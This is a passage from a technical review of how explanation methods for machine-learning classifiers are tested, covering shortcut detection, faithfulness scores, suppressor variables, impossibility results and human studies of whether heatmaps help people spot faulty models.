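2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched its description, and software merged near-duplicates. This left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical filter kept patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in a part set aside. The software then selected ten.
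4. In the counter-evidence test, the researchers looked at pairs that contained the pattern but had a different correct label. They checked whether the classifier gave the pattern's label more often there than in pairs without the pattern.
5. In the counterfactual check, GPT-4o made a small edit that removed the pattern but kept the correct label. The code confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B checked the label.

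All ten patterns passed the counter-evidence test for both BERT and RoBERTa. But pairs with a pattern may differ from other pairs in many ways, so this test cannot prove that the pattern caused the answers. The counterfactual check compares each pair with its own edited version:

Δp = average of [p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)]

A pattern counted as used if the probability fell by more than three percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

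| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Δp for BERT, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
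| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The last row is weak evidence that a strong pattern in the data need not affect the model, though Ravuru and Srivastava present it as proof. They had only 27 usable edited pairs for this pattern, and by their own calculation the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. So the verdict "no" means only that they did not find an effect.

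A "yes" also depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited sentence pairs strictly kept their label. Some of the other edits weakened the meaning, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". If faulty edits lowered a good model's confidence in a contradiction by 70 points on a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by seven points, about as much as for several patterns here. But RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, and its probabilities barely moved for three patterns that affected BERT, so faulty edits are unlikely to explain those three differences.

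On a collection of online comments, both models used all ten patterns selected for predicting toxicity. For BERT, removing names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered the probability of "toxic" by 52 points. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it the most, by 67 points, but these words are arguably real evidence of toxicity and not a shortcut. GPT-4o removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the figures overstate each pattern's individual effect.

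For film reviews, the check found no effect for any of the 13 patterns it could test, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb". The models surely use words like these, but an edit that must keep a review negative may replace "terrible" with "awful", and a long review contains plenty of other criticism, so the result shows that the models did not depend on those particular words.

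The procedure cannot find a shortcut, such as a topic or a writing style, that does not fit into a short true-or-false test.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts with little data

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether developers could find and correct shortcuts in small image datasets. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the versions described here, a shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images, which left eight training and two validation images in each group that broke this pattern, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark.

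Ordinary validation did not reveal the use of a shortcut. One network had to classify small squares as dark or bright, and the brightness of the background also predicted the class. The network scored 97.5% on the validation images but 51.1% on a test set in which the background no longer predicted the class.

The researchers used SpRAy, the heatmap clustering that had exposed the aeroplane padding, to find the groups. It worked almost perfectly for the squares but gave usable groups for only five of the nine dataset versions. In the smiling dataset, only 20% of the images it assigned to one exceptional group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand, knowing which shortcut to look for. A developer without that knowledge would probably do worse. Clear heatmaps did not reliably produce good clusters, and some poor-looking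 heatmaps produced excellent ones.

They then compared five ways of correcting the networks:

- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC removes the direction that stands for the shortcut from the network's activations.
- RR-ClArC penalizes the network for being sensitive to that direction.
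- CFKD alters an image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

CFKD therefore also works as a test for detecting features that nobody suspected beforehand. If making a watermark more visible is enough to change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the watermark affects the answer. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, when the first four methods received the true group labels.

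| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer tissue, hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
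| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine versions, but Bender had helped develop it, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which amounts to an expert who is never misled by the shortcut. CFKD brought no improvement on a second version of the cancer dataset, and the researchers could not tell why because they lacked the expertise to judge altered tissue images.

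Choosing among corrected networks was also difficult, because with two validation images per exceptional group, a network could look good by luck. Every task had two classes and one designated shortcut.

### Asking why one class and not another

The deletion score considers one class at a time, so a method might do well on it while drawing nearly the same heatmap for every class, as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose four faithfulness scores for more specific questions. For "Why a sports car and not a convertible?", let A be the predicted class and B its rival. The software takes a heatmap of the evidence for B over A and blacks out its top pixels in steps from 10% to 90%. With x_α as the altered image,

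CCS = area under the curve of [f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)]

A high score means that the sports car stays well ahead once the evidence for a convertible is gone. For "Why a sports car and not other cars?", the heatmap marks what distinguishes A from the other cars k:

CGC = area under the curve of ½ [f_A(x) − f_A(x_α) + average over k of (f_k(x_α) − f_k(x))]

Here the sports car should lose probability and the other cars should gain it. The remaining two scores are for "Why a car?" and "Why a car and not a truck?".

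The CCS formula is weak because it does not subtract A's initial lead. If the sports car begins at 0.90 and the convertible at 0.05, a heatmap that marks only irrelevant sky could leave the lead at 0.85 and score well.

Elisha and colleagues tested ten combinations of explanation method and network type. Iterated integrated attributions, a method that three of the four researchers had helped develop, came first on all four new scores. It came third on an older contrastive score. The researchers treat this as a sign that the older score is faulty, but it could equally be a sign that the new scores are.

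The overall trends stayed the same when the researchers replaced the black filling with blur, noise and other alternatives. This is some evidence that the choice of filling matters less than critics fear when researchers average over many images. But all of these fillings can still create inputs that are unfamiliar to the model.

### What each test requires

| Test | Access to the model | Labels and other material | Prior suspicion |
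|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, sufficiency, comprehensiveness | Probabilities for altered inputs | An explanation to test | None |
| ROAR | Heatmaps for all images, and many rounds of training | Labelled training and test data | None |
| Targeted change | Answers to altered inputs | An edit that keeps the correct answer known | A specific cue |
| UNMASK | Probabilities for altered texts | Labelled examples and two language models | None, but the cue must fit a short rule |
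| SpRAy | Internal values, to compute heatmaps | A person who can interpret the clusters | Helpful in practice |
| CFKD | The model, and the ability to retrain it | An image generator and a reliable teacher | None |
| Contrastive scores | Probabilities for altered images | A contrastive heatmap and, for three scores, groups of related classes | A rival class or group for three scores |

Someone who sees only a commercial model's answers cannot draw a deletion curve directly, but can still change a specific part of the input. They can roughly estimate how likely each answer is by asking several times with each version.

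## Disagreement over what the correct explanation is

Changing the input shows what a model's answer depends on, but researchers disagree about whether a correct explanation should report exactly that. Some call an explanation correct if it highlights what people would mark. Zhang and colleagues do this in Saliency-Bench, which has eight image datasets with "ground-truth" explanations, although they score faithfulness separately. Three of the eight use the outline of the foreground object in place of a person's reasons.

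Most researchers who write about faithfulness, including Jacovi and Goldberg, want an explanation to reflect what the model computes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, instead require every highlighted feature to be statistically associated with the label.

A single heatmap can be correct by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose a classifier separates photographs of white mugs from those of grey ones. A white mug in dim light can look as dark as a grey mug in bright light, so the classifier compares the mug's brightness with that of the wall behind it. Most of the white mugs have a price tag, but this classifier doesn't use it.

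| Part of the photograph | Would a person mark it? | Does it predict the label? | Does the classifier use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wall | No | No | Yes |
| Price tag | No | Yes | No |

A heatmap that highlights the mug and the wall correctly shows what the classifier computes, but highlighting the wall is a mistake by the other two standards. The watermark that Clark and colleagues put on images of cats and dogs equally often could have had the same role as the wall.

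### Human marks as a standard

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested whether models need the words that people mark as rationales. They computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the human rationales in six text datasets, reversing the sufficiency scale so that 1 is the best score on both.

For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5, which means that removing the marked words often left much of the model's confidence intact. Sufficiency was higher, at 0.77 on one set of sentence pairs and 0.85 on MultiRC, but in five of the six datasets it was lower for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

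Sometimes the annotators marked too little. One left out the title of an album when marking the evidence for its release date. Another marked only one of two personal attacks in a comment, so removing the marked words changed almost nothing. In other cases the model was at fault, as when it failed to recognize that "sits" and "laying" made two sentences contradictory.

A high score can mislead too. If a comment contains no attack, annotators mark nothing, and a model that answers "no attack" for an empty text gives this empty rationale nearly perfect sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the marked words with no words at all:

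normalized sufficiency = 1 − [p(full text) − p(marked words)] / [p(full text) − p(no words)]

An empty rationale then scores 0.

These results don't show that the annotators misunderstood the texts. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the marked sentences, and the annotators of the long film reviews were not told to mark all the evidence.

### When low overlap reveals a shortcut

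In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan averaged the overlap between heatmaps and human masks over whole datasets to look for shortcuts. They trained two networks on handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. The square's colour matched the digit in one network's training data and was random in the other's. Both networks scored over 98% on test images where the colour matched the digit.

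For the network trained with random colours, the strongest gradient fell on the digit in 70% of those images and never in the square. For the other network, it fell on the digit in 5% and in the square in 94%. The square was equally visible to both networks, so its salience cannot explain the difference.

They found a similar contrast in classifiers that detect smiles. One had learned to use hair colour and scored 94% on test photographs with the same bias, but 66% on balanced ones. The brightest point of its Grad-CAM heatmap was never on the mouth.

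Low overlap is good evidence of a shortcut only if the heatmap is faithful and the mask includes all the legitimate evidence. Bang and colleagues also trained three smile classifiers on balanced photographs. All three were 92 to 93% accurate, but the brightest point of their heatmaps was on the mouth in 84%, 39% and 0.2% of photographs. The last classifier's heatmaps mostly marked the nose. If the mask covered only the mouth, that classifier would look about as bad as the one that used hair colour.

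High overlap is weaker evidence that a model is sound, because the shortcut may lie inside the mask, as the cubes' grey colour did in Stammer and colleagues' study.

Bang and colleagues also scored 195 ImageNet models, to study how the overlap score behaves rather than to identify which models used shortcuts. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so scores from different methods are not comparable. A higher score did not predict how well a model's features would work on another image collection.

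### A feature that helps without predicting the label

The wall behind the mug is a suppressor. Let z be 1 for a white mug and −1 for a grey one, and let d be the brightness of the lamp, which is independent of z. The mug's brightness is x₁ = z + d and the wall's is x₂ = d. A linear classifier computes

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁z + (w₁ + w₂)d

The lamp cancels out if w₂ = −w₁. Weights of 1 and −1 therefore give f = z, which is always right.

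| Mug | Lamp (d) | Mug's brightness (x₁) | Wall's brightness (x₂) | Score (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grey | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Grey | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The mug's brightness alone does not distinguish the first row from the third. The wall's brightness depends only on the lamp, so alone it gives no information about the mug's colour. Yet for the grey mug in the second row, integrated gradients with a black baseline assign 2 to the mug and −3 to the wall, so the wall's attribution is larger in magnitude.

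*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what common methods do in a noisier version of this example. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor importance. Deletion tests do too, because predictions get worse without it. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

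Methods that take account of correlations in the data can avoid this. One of them, called Pattern, scores each feature by how it varies together with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the mug example f equals z, so Pattern gives the mug 1 and the wall 0.

Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions should leave suppressors unmarked because people take "important" to mean "related to the label". In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted might conclude that age affects the risk, or reject a sound model. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose the statistical association property:

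feature j has importance ⇒ xⱼ and the label are not independent

They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. In the mug example, the score stays the same however bright the lamp is.

Whether the classifier uses the wall depends on what changes. Turning up the lamp brightens both the mug and the wall, so the score stays the same, but repainting the wall changes only x₂. If repainting raises x₂ from 3 to 5 behind a white mug, the score becomes 4 − 5 = −1 and the classifier answers "grey". A developer whose heatmap left out the wall would have no warning of this failure.

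*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) defends attributions that give importance only to the features in a model's formula. Pattern does not meet this condition. The classifier ignores the price tag, but the tag usually accompanies white mugs, so its covariance with the score is positive.

The mug example is deliberately simple. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper on the same problem, acknowledges that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

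### Suppressors in images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested 16 attribution methods on images of T-shaped and L-shaped figures against different backgrounds. In some images the background noise was independent at every pixel. In others they smoothed it, so that a pixel beside the figure had nearly the same noise as one on it. A model can then subtract the first pixel from the second to cancel most of the noise, as the mug classifier does with the wall. They trained up to three types of model on each of four tasks and counted only attribution to the figures as correct.

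Smoothing the noise lowered the scores in most cases. On two tasks with smoothed noise, an edge filter that ignores the model beat nearly all the attribution methods. In one of these tasks, the figures moved and rotated, and the researchers warn that the figures stood out unusually clearly there. Pattern-based methods did well on the linear task but worse when the figures moved.

The accuracy scores suggest that the models did use the background. On the linear task, logistic regression scored 89.7% with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, although the researchers had given the figures less weight in the smoothed images. Using the background to cancel noise would explain the higher score, and would mean that some of the attribution the benchmark counts as false is faithful.

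Another task shows a problem with the statistical association property. Each image contains both figures, and each figure is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two figures have the same sign. Neither figure predicts the class by itself, so applying the property one pixel at a time would rule out marking either. The benchmark avoids this by also accepting features that determine the label by construction.

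### Equally accurate models with different cues

If a correct explanation must match what the model computes, a dataset does not determine which explanation is correct. When every mug in a collection has a handle and a price tag, and no bowl has either, one network can learn to identify mugs by the handle and another by the tag. Both classify every photograph correctly, but the correct heatmap is different for each network. The three smile classifiers may be a real example, although their heatmaps alone don't prove what they used.

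*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, checked in the formal language Lean, about ranking correlated features when several models are equally good. No ranking can be at once faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. If one network relies more on the handle and the other more on the tag, any single order is wrong for one of them. Someone who needs to explain only one of the networks can drop the requirement of a shared ranking.

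### What an attribution can prove about a model

Even for one fixed model, a user may not be able to answer their question from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions show how a model responds when a feature changes slightly. Its main theorem covers complete, linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline.

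Linearity means that if a model simply adds separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The earlier example of a tag with brightness t = 2 and a baseline of 0 shows the problem. Completeness fixes the tag's attribution at f(2) − f(0).

| Score | Attribution to the tag | Effect of brightening the tag slightly |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of t and 1 | 1 | None |
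| The distance between t and 1 | 0 | The score rises |

The attribution depends on the score at two points, while the effect of a small change depends on the slope at one of them. A flexible model can therefore have any attribution together with any behaviour near the input.

Suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart from the attribution alone, such as a score that responds to the tag and one that doesn't. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the response when it exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out. Taking the worst case over all the models allowed, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

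specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee for flexible models such as neural networks, but it does not prove that attributions are uninformative for the networks people usually train. It does not cover linear models or changes that reach the baseline. In the first row of the table, for example, removing the tag would lower the score by exactly 1, which is the tag's attribution. The plain gradient also reliably detects the effect of a sufficiently small change.

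Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, changing features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they provide little evidence about whether a heatmap can find a tag made of hundreds of pixels.

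Their alternative is to query the model directly. If a user tries n random values of one feature, the probability of detecting a response is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in the score that matters, δ is the range of values tried and L limits how fast the score can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. For ten watermark pixels that may matter in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. Removing the whole watermark takes one query, but tests only that change.

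### Choosing a standard for a purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of explanation depends on what the user wants to learn, using two versions of SHAP as examples. Both versions need to score inputs with some features hidden. The interventional version fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones. The observational version fills in values that usually accompany the known ones, so it can give importance to a feature the model never received. In a mortality model that did not use body mass index, the observational version still gave the index importance because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs.

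For a person refused a loan, Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version, because the person wants to know what would change the bank's decision. They tested this by setting applicants' features to the average one at a time, in the order each version ranked them. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was nearly guaranteed, since for a linear model the interventional attribution is

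φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average. Haufe and colleagues add that a change which satisfies the model may have no effect on whether the person repays.

The interventional version can also test a model on combinations of features that never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this is why Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management.

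A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the data than about any one model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The observational version of SHAP found more of the 40. Using a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes had a similar benefit without switching to the observational version. In either case, the ranking only suggests candidates, and the biologist needs experiments to establish which genes have an effect.

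To reveal shortcuts, an explanation must reflect what the model computes, whether or not the cue it uses is informative or sensible. Human annotations become useful once a developer knows which region the model relies on, because a radiologist can then judge whether that region is a proper basis for the diagnosis.

Some questions need more than one standard. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator checking whether a hiring model treats applicants unfairly because of their sex. The regulator must first know whether the model's score depends on sex. If it does, the regulator needs the data to tell whether the model uses sex as a predictor of job performance or to remove a difference between men and women from another feature.

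## Whether people detect the wrong cue from explanations

A heatmap that exposes a shortcut is useful only if someone notices the problem and acts on it. Researchers test whether people do this by training models with known faults and asking people to judge the models using explanations.

### Dog-breed classifiers with planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

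One model was sound. The others had been trained on wrong labels, lost the trained weights of their top layer, been tested on breeds missing from their training data, or learned to rely on the background. Participants gave the sound model median ratings of 4 with gradient heatmaps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The model trained on wrong labels got medians of 1, 2 and 1. Participants also rejected the models with lost weights and unfamiliar breeds. They judged all three rejected models mainly by their predictions, which were visibly wrong, and rarely by the heatmaps.

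The heatmaps could hardly have helped people detect the wrong labels. In a related test on birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for the same photograph from a network that had learned its correct label and one that had learned a wrong label, and the heatmaps looked much alike. When a network had lost weights, some methods drew nearly the same heatmap as before, as in the randomization tests of 2018.

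The model that relied on backgrounds was the exception. For each type of heatmap, most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The median ratings fell to 2, 2 and 3, but some people still recommended the model, and the group rejected it less firmly than the other faulty models. The heatmaps raised doubts, but often not enough to settle whether participants would recommend the model.

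Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the same models without them. Most people can also tell when a model misidentifies a familiar dog, and Adebayo and colleagues note that participants might rely less on predictions in a field they know nothing about.

### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

Researchers can check whether an explanation shows a shortcut before they ask whether people notice it. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three marks to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images that showed the condition. The marks were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted strip that covered the bottom of the image. The test images had the marks in the same proportion.

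Their main score is

confounder sensitivity = (marked pixels among the top 10% of attributions) / (all marked pixels)

where the marked pixels are those the added mark covers. A second score measures how similar the explanations are with and without the mark. For both, they used only X-rays where adding the mark changed the classifier's answer.

SHAP performed best of the five methods applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. It was extremely good at finding the tag, which is small enough to fit inside one of its patches, but struggled with the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that first draws a map for each disease and then predicts from those maps, gave the most balanced results. It was the only method that showed the bright lines in a way people could easily interpret. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM did poorly.

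Guided backpropagation highlighted the added marks about equally strongly whether or not the training images had contained them. Sun and colleagues consider this a failure because they argue that the score should be zero for a classifier that never saw the marks in training. But they tested that classifier only on images where the mark had changed its answer, so attributing some of the answer to the mark was faithful for that classifier too.

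The study had no human participants, and calculating its scores requires knowing where the mark is. The scores show that SHAP would help a developer confirm a suspicion about a hospital tag, but not that the developer would think to check the tag.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, studied the harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, where the task is to estimate the patient's stage of development. In each dataset they added a signal to one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

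To check that a model had learned the signal, the researchers added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% of those images switched to the signal's class. It counted as normal if, for every combination of signal and class, fewer than 10% switched.

The tests covered four heatmap methods and two other types of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV uses concept activation vectors to score how much a class depends on a concept the user names. Influence functions rank training images by how much each one affected the model's result on a test image.

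For heatmaps, they made three comparisons using the structural similarity index. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The table gives results for the hand X-rays.

| What they compared | What a high value means | Tag: gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's heatmap with the signal present, and an ideal heatmap of the signal | The heatmap finds a known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
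| Heatmaps from the shortcut model and the normal model, signal absent | The heatmap gives no warning | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Heatmaps from the shortcut model and the normal model, signal present | The heatmap raises a false alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none marked the blur well, even though the researchers knew where it was. The methods also tended to mark the tag when the normal model did not use it, much as Clark and colleagues' heatmaps marked irrelevant watermarks.

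When the signal was absent, guided backpropagation produced similar heatmaps for both models, so an engineer who inspected only untagged X-rays would see nothing unusual. The gradient's value of 0.37 is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods gives a warning in this situation, but 0.37 is weak similarity by their own rule, so the two models' gradient heatmaps did differ. Gradients may differ that much between any two separately trained networks, and comparing two normal models would show whether they do.

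TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between the normal and shortcut models. Influence functions worked if the test image contained the signal, because the top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. In both cases the user has to choose the right concept or image, which requires already suspecting the signal.

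### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed models for deployment on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants in the control condition saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
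|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who did not know that a shortcut might exist did not clearly reject the shortcut model, whichever explanation they saw. Those who did know rejected it only with TCAV, not with heatmaps.

Among uninformed participants, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. With influence functions, the rating of the normal model fell by the same amount, so people became more cautious without telling the models apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the shortcut model was rated one point lower than the normal model, which would have helped somewhat if a developer treated a rating of 3 as a reason to investigate.

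### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain evidence of an unknown shortcut that people miss. They trained 200 networks on images of simple shapes, half of them with a planted shortcut. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each type to tell which type an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

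Using heatmaps, the classifier scored 80% when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 84% to 90% even on images from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut, but only 59% to 69% on images from the other classes that did not contain it.

These results weaken the claim that heatmaps contain no warning when the signal is absent. Cardozo and colleagues also show that the 2022 similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a simple test of finding a known signal, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, while a perfect heatmap scored 1. But their classifier learned from 140 correctly labeled networks, each with the same shortcut or none. A developer usually has one network and no labels, and people often can't see the differences the classifier used.

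*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, a system that tries to make the evidence easier to see by generating altered chest X-rays that show what its predictions respond to. The paper reports that an experienced radiologist searched these images for confounders and found, for instance, that a catheter tended to accompany a disease. Three radiologists then found the same confounders in many of the real X-rays. Nobody had planted the catheters, so the images helped an expert discover a possible confounder. Finding one this way does not establish how much a catheter changes the prediction for a particular patient.

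*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the segments of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models describe the segments, and another language model looks for recurring concepts in the descriptions. A person then reads a short list of sounds instead of hundreds of separate explanations, but still has to judge which sounds are legitimate cues.

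### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomized survey published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were 73% accurate. They then saw six cases with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps.

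| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points before rounding, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the harm.

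The heatmaps showed the fault. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows this model's heatmap for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The heatmap highlights the bones, whose density reflects age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed this patient with pneumonia.

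A heatmap should be most useful in a case like this, where it exposes the shortcut. Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means as well as what it shows. The survey also gave each clinician only three biased cases, too few to give them much chance of noticing that the predictions were based on age. It measured how well clinicians diagnosed patients, not whether they would have called the model faulty, so a clinician may have been suspicious of the model and still been swayed by its prediction.

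### Choosing a model and predicting its answers

Developers also use explanations to choose between models. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience two models meant to detect trains and buses. One had been trained on wrong labels and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After 32 practice images, participants judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images.

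Participants were right 68% of the time without heatmaps, and no type of heatmap made a statistically significant difference. They scored 80% with SmoothGrad on the practice images only, and 49% with SmoothGrad on the test images as well, a fall that was not quite statistically significant. An artificial "oracle" heatmap, which followed simple rules and nearly gave away the answer, raised accuracy only to between 72% and 76%. The samples were small, and each average had a margin of error of about ten points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

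In a second task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer after part of an image was blurred. The answer hardly ever changed when the model had detected no train or bus, and noticing this pattern would have helped participants. Of those without heatmaps, 83% described it, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One participant with Grad-CAM concluded instead that the model had trouble with vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees. Detailed heatmaps may have drawn attention away from the model's behaviour.

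In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 1,150 people tried to predict a classifier's answers after seeing a few examples. Uninformative explanations made them worse at it than no explanation.

### Simulated users

An explanation can fail to help study participants because it lacks the necessary information or because they can't use it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separate these causes by training an algorithm on exactly what a participant would see. If the algorithm can't learn the right answers, people probably can't either.

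The experiments used models that predict from tables of personal data. In one task, users had to say whether the model's score would rise if a certain feature increased. In the other, they had to detect a fault in the training data, where someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. For each task, 20 people per explanation practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its explanation is the model itself.

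| Task | Explanation | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of increasing a feature | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Faulty ages in the training data | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
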